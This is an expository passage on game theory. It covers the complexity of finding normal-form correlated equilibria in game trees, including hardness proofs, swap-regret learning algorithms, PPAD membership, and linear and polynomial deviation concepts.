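Their proof begins with a game that checks whether a formula is true for every assignment of its n variables. The formula is a list of alternatives, and at least one of them must hold. One player, the assigner, gives each variable a truth value. Another, the checker, names an alternative that these values make true. Each variable also has a doubter. Chance picks one of these small tests:

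- The assigner sets a variable, and the checker names an alternative without knowing which variable it was. They pass if the value doesn't contradict the alternative.
- The assigner sets a variable, and the doubter of a later variable has to name its value.
- The assigner sets a variable, and its doubter can bet on the value. The doubter gets 1 for a correct bet, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. The players pass only if the doubter declines.

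The mediator wants the players to pass every test. In an NFCE, the doubter of the fifth variable reads the answers for all tests at the start, so it knows the first four values when considering the bet. It declines the bet only if the fifth variable is equally likely to be true or false given those four. The same holds for every variable, so all 2ⁿ assignments must be equally likely, and the formula must be true under each. With 30 variables, there are only 495 small tests, but the mediator must randomize over more than a billion profiles.

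An EFCE of this game can be much simpler. A doubter who faces the bet hasn't opened any slips about earlier variables, so each variable only has to be balanced by itself. If an assignment and its exact opposite both make the formula true, the mediator can toss a coin to choose between them.

Cheval and colleagues adapted this game to prove PSPACE-hardness, using formulas of the form "for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that for every x₃...". Only the "for every" variables have a doubter who can bet, so the mediator can choose each of the other variables to suit the ones before it.

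A computer can solve the problem in exponential time by writing out the whole payoff table and solving Aumann's linear program. *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (Cheval, Horn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Florian Horn has since raised the lower bound to match, so the problem is EXPTIME-complete in games with chance moves. It therefore has no polynomial-time algorithm, even if P = NP. The known lower bound is weaker for games without chance moves. Cheval and colleagues had claimed PSPACE-hardness for those games too, but withdrew the claim in July 2026 after finding a gap in the proof.

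This reverses the order of difficulty in payoff tables, where the best correlated equilibrium is easy to find and the best Nash equilibrium is hard. In game trees, a computer can decide with polynomial memory whether a Nash equilibrium can reach a given payoff sum, because the question amounts to whether some polynomial equations and inequalities have a real solution. Players in a Nash equilibrium randomise independently, so one short behaviour strategy per player describes it, whereas the best NFCE may have no such short description.

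### Getting close to an NFCE by learning

Finding the best NFCE is hard, but there may still be an efficient way to find some NFCE. One approach is to let players learn, as they do for EFCE, but with a stricter kind of regret called swap regret. It compares what a player earned with what they would have earned under the best rule for replacing whole plans, such as "whenever I played plan s, play s′ instead". If every player's average swap regret is at most ε, the record of play is an ε-NFCE, just as low trigger regret gives an ε-EFCE.

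Until 2023, the known methods needed at least as many rounds as a player has strategies. In a tree with 300 parallel left-or-right decisions, that is about 2·10⁹⁰ rounds. In *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria*, Peng and Rubinstein (2023) replaced the number of strategies with its logarithm, raised to a power that grows with 1/ε. Yuval Dagan and co-authors independently found a very similar algorithm.

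The algorithm runs about 1/ε copies of an ordinary regret minimiser and plays the average of their choices. Each copy works on a much longer timescale than the one before, by a factor that depends on log N, where N is the number of strategies. The factors multiply, so the number of rounds is of order

(log N)^(1/ε),

leaving out constants in the exponent and smaller factors. The table applies this simplified formula to the tree with 300 decisions, for payoffs between 0 and 1.

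| Error ε | Rounds |
|---|---|
| ½ | 90,000 |
| 1/10 | about 6·10²⁴ |
| 1/100 | about 5·10²⁴⁷ |

For any fixed ε, the running time is polynomial in the size of the game tree, so the method is a polynomial-time approximation scheme. It settled a question many researchers had expected to have a negative answer, but it is useful only for rough approximations.

### Why learning cannot do much better

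*The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, by Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), shows that on some trees, every learning rule needs a number of rounds exponential in a power of the tree's size if the allowed swap regret shrinks as a fixed power of that size. For trigger regret, the number of rounds grows only with 1/ε².

In these trees, the learner picks one of k branches, sees one of n observations and then answers yes or no. A plan consists of a branch and an answer for each of the n observations. An adversary secretly draws a huge number of random target plans and in each round rewards the learner for agreeing with one of them. The score is the share of matching answers minus the share of different ones, or 0 if the learner picked another branch.

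Two random plans on the same branch agree on about half the answers, so their score is close to 0. With 10,000 observations, the probability that the score differs from 0 by more than 0.1 is at most about 4·10⁻²². A learner that aims at one target therefore scores almost nothing against the others, and it can't guess a target before that target first appears. The small tree behaves almost like a payoff table with one row per target, and Dagan and co-authors had already shown that swap regret falls very slowly in such tables.

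The result applies even to learners with unlimited computing power, because they lack information that only further rounds can provide. However, it concerns a learner who faces an adversary, so it doesn't rule out an algorithm that knows the whole game and computes an NFCE in some other way.

### No harder than a Nash equilibrium

Any NFCE problem on game trees belongs to PPAD if the task is to find an exact equilibrium with no condition on its quality. Cheval and colleagues proved this in November 2026 for any number of players, with or without chance moves. An efficient algorithm for Nash equilibria of two-player payoff tables would thus also give one for NFCEs of game trees. Their construction has four steps:

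1. Find behaviour strategies that are very close to a Nash equilibrium. Kousha Etessami had shown that this problem is in PPAD.
2. Rewrite each player's behaviour strategy as a mixture of a small number of plans.
3. Choose a small set of profiles from these plans, with weights that leave the gain from every deviation unchanged.
4. Solve a linear program for new weights on the same profiles that make the equilibrium exact.

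Step 4 relies on the arithmetic of linear programs. For a fixed set of profiles, the smallest achievable gain from deviating is a fraction, and the numbers in the game limit how large its denominator can be. The gain is therefore either 0 or at least some positive number η, which a computer can calculate in advance. If the first three steps produce an equilibrium where the gain is below η, some weights on the same profiles must reduce it to 0.

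The final equilibrium has at most

K = 1 + Σ dᵢ(dᵢ + 1)

profiles, where dᵢ adds up the number of moves minus one over all of player i's information sets. In Kuhn poker, dᵢ is 6 for both players, so K = 85, compared with 4,096 profiles in total. An arbitrary NFCE can thus always be short, even in games where the best one needs exponentially many profiles.

Membership in PPAD is an upper bound, so it doesn't show that finding an NFCE is hard. But Cheval and colleagues proved that the problem is PPAD-hard for two-player game trees when the answer may contain only a limited number of profiles.

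Their proof starts with a game given by a payoff table with r moves per player, for which an approximate Nash equilibrium is hard to find. A public coin flip determines whether the players play this game or a matching game. In the matching game, each player picks one of m labels. Player 1 gets 1 if the labels match, and player 2 gets 1 if they differ. In an NFCE, neither player's plan may reveal anything about the other's label, so all m² pairs of labels must be equally likely, which alone requires at least m² profiles.

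If the limit is only slightly above m², the mediator has almost no profiles left for correlating play in the hard game. The players' moves in that game are then nearly independent, so they form an approximate Nash equilibrium. For r = 10, the proof uses m = 8,192. The matching game requires at least m² = 67,108,864 profiles, and the limit is 67,256,401, or 0.2% more. Any NFCE within this limit gives an approximate Nash equilibrium of the hard game with an error of at most 0.034.

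The hardness comes from limiting how many profiles the mediator may use. With more profiles, the mediator can correlate the moves in the hard game, and the resulting equilibrium no longer yields a Nash equilibrium. The proof doesn't extend to a limit twice as high, and nobody has shown that finding an NFCE is PPAD-hard without a limit.

### Hardness in wider classes of games

Anagnostides and colleagues proved PPAD-hardness for any polynomial limit on the number of profiles, but only in wider classes of games. One is concave games, where each player picks a point in a convex set and has a payoff that is concave in their own choice. Game trees are a special case where the points are realisation plans and the payoffs are linear. The problem could still be easy for game trees, and Anagnostides and colleagues list that question as open.

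The proof uses an imitation game. Player 1 picks a point x and wants to be close to player 2's point y, while player 2 wants to be close to f(x) for a given function f. In a Nash equilibrium, x = y = f(x), so x is a fixed point of f. Fixed points are PPAD-hard to find. A correlated equilibrium only has to produce a fixed set, in which every point is an average of the images of points in the set. If f rotates a square by 90 degrees, its four corners form a fixed set, although the only fixed point is the centre.

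To recover a fixed point, Anagnostides and colleagues run several slowed-down copies of f at once, each moving a point x only a small part of the way towards f(x). The points in a cycle of a few tiny steps must lie close together and near a fixed point. The number of profiles matters here too, because a long enough cycle of tiny steps could still contain points that are far apart. With copies at several speeds, the argument also works for fixed sets that are not cycles. The researchers then extended the result to games on polytopes where payoffs are linear in each player's own choice, as in a game tree, but their polytopes have constraints that no game tree produces.

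The same six researchers also showed how to compute an NFCE efficiently in Markov games with a fixed number of players and rounds, in which everyone sees the current state before choosing a move.

### Linear deviations

Farina and Pipis introduced the linear correlated equilibrium (LCE) in 2023. A player's drawn plan is a list x of zeros and ones, with one entry per sequence. In an LCE, no player can gain by replacing x with φ(x), where φ is any linear function that maps every valid realisation plan to a valid one.

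Trigger deviations are linear because each depends on one entry of the plan. If the plan contains the trigger, the entry is 1 and the player's own continuation replaces the rest of the plan. Otherwise, the entry is 0 and the plan stays the same. Every LCE is therefore an EFCE. Every NFCE is an LCE because an NFCE deters all ways of replacing a plan, linear or not.

The first signalling game, in which chance decides whether the student is good or bad, shows what a linear deviation can do that a trigger deviation can't. Consider the rule "when bad, send the signal recommended to the good student". It replaces two entries of the plan:

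x′(bad: X) = x(good: X)

x′(bad: Y) = x(good: Y)

The rule is linear and always gives a valid plan. A trigger deviation can't express it, because a bad student never opens the good student's envelope. In the EFCE with the random password, copying raises the bad student's payoff from 3 to 6, so this EFCE is not an LCE.

In every LCE of this game, the professor refuses everyone, as in every NFCE. This is because the copying rule and its reverse, which is also linear, ensure that both types have the same chance of acceptance.

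A stronger concept thus protects against better-informed players, but it can also rule out the outcome that made the mediator useful. In this game, moving from EFCE to LCE already loses everything that moving to NFCE would.

An LCE is nevertheless easy to find. There may be exponentially many plans, but a linear function needs only a table with at most one coefficient for each pair of sequences. Farina and Pipis showed in 2023 that polynomially many linear constraints describe which tables turn valid plans into valid plans. They used this description to build a learning method that approaches an LCE.

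Their 2024 algorithm uses the same description to find an exact LCE in polynomial time. The mediator's responses are fixed points of φ. For the copying rule, a fixed point is any strategy in which good and bad students send X with the same probability.

In 2025, Daskalakis and co-authors extended both results to general convex games. The 2024 algorithm needs an efficient way to check whether a linear function is a valid deviation. The newer method needs only a way to check whether a strategy is valid, as Anagnostides and colleagues explain. The earlier result was already enough for game trees, so this progress again concerns wider classes of games.

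### Beyond linear deviations

A linear deviation can use slips from several envelopes, but it can't react to a particular combination of them. Suppose the mediator draws the good and the bad student's signals independently at random. The professor accepts only X if the two signals agree and only Y if they differ. Knowing just one of the signals doesn't help predict whether the professor will accept X or Y, and no linear deviation gets a bad student in with a probability above ½. A student who reads both signals can work out which the professor will accept and always get in.

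That deviation multiplies entries of the plan, as in

x′(bad: X) = x(good: X)·x(bad: X) + x(good: Y)·x(bad: Y),

so it is a polynomial of degree two. Brian Hu Zhang, Ioannis Anagnostides and co-authors gave efficient algorithms for such deviations, as long as a polynomial number of features is enough to describe them. A feature is a fixed function of the plan, such as a product of two entries, and every allowed deviation must be a linear combination of the features. Fixed points of nonlinear functions can be hard to find, so the method makes do with approximate ones that hold only on average, as in the extension of ellipsoid against hope. It can still reach very high precision, because its running time grows with a power of log(1/ε).

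The method becomes impractical when the number of features grows too large. For the player with 30 parallel left-or-right decisions from the introduction, a polynomial of degree two can combine the recommendations at two information sets, one of degree three can combine those at three, and so on.

| Highest degree | Features |
|---|---|
| 1 | 31 |
| 2 | 466 |
| 3 | 4,526 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 |

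For any fixed degree, the number of features and the running time are polynomial in the size of the tree. At degree 30, a deviation can depend on the whole plan in any way, and the equilibrium is an NFCE. There are then as many features as plans, so using features no longer makes the description smaller.
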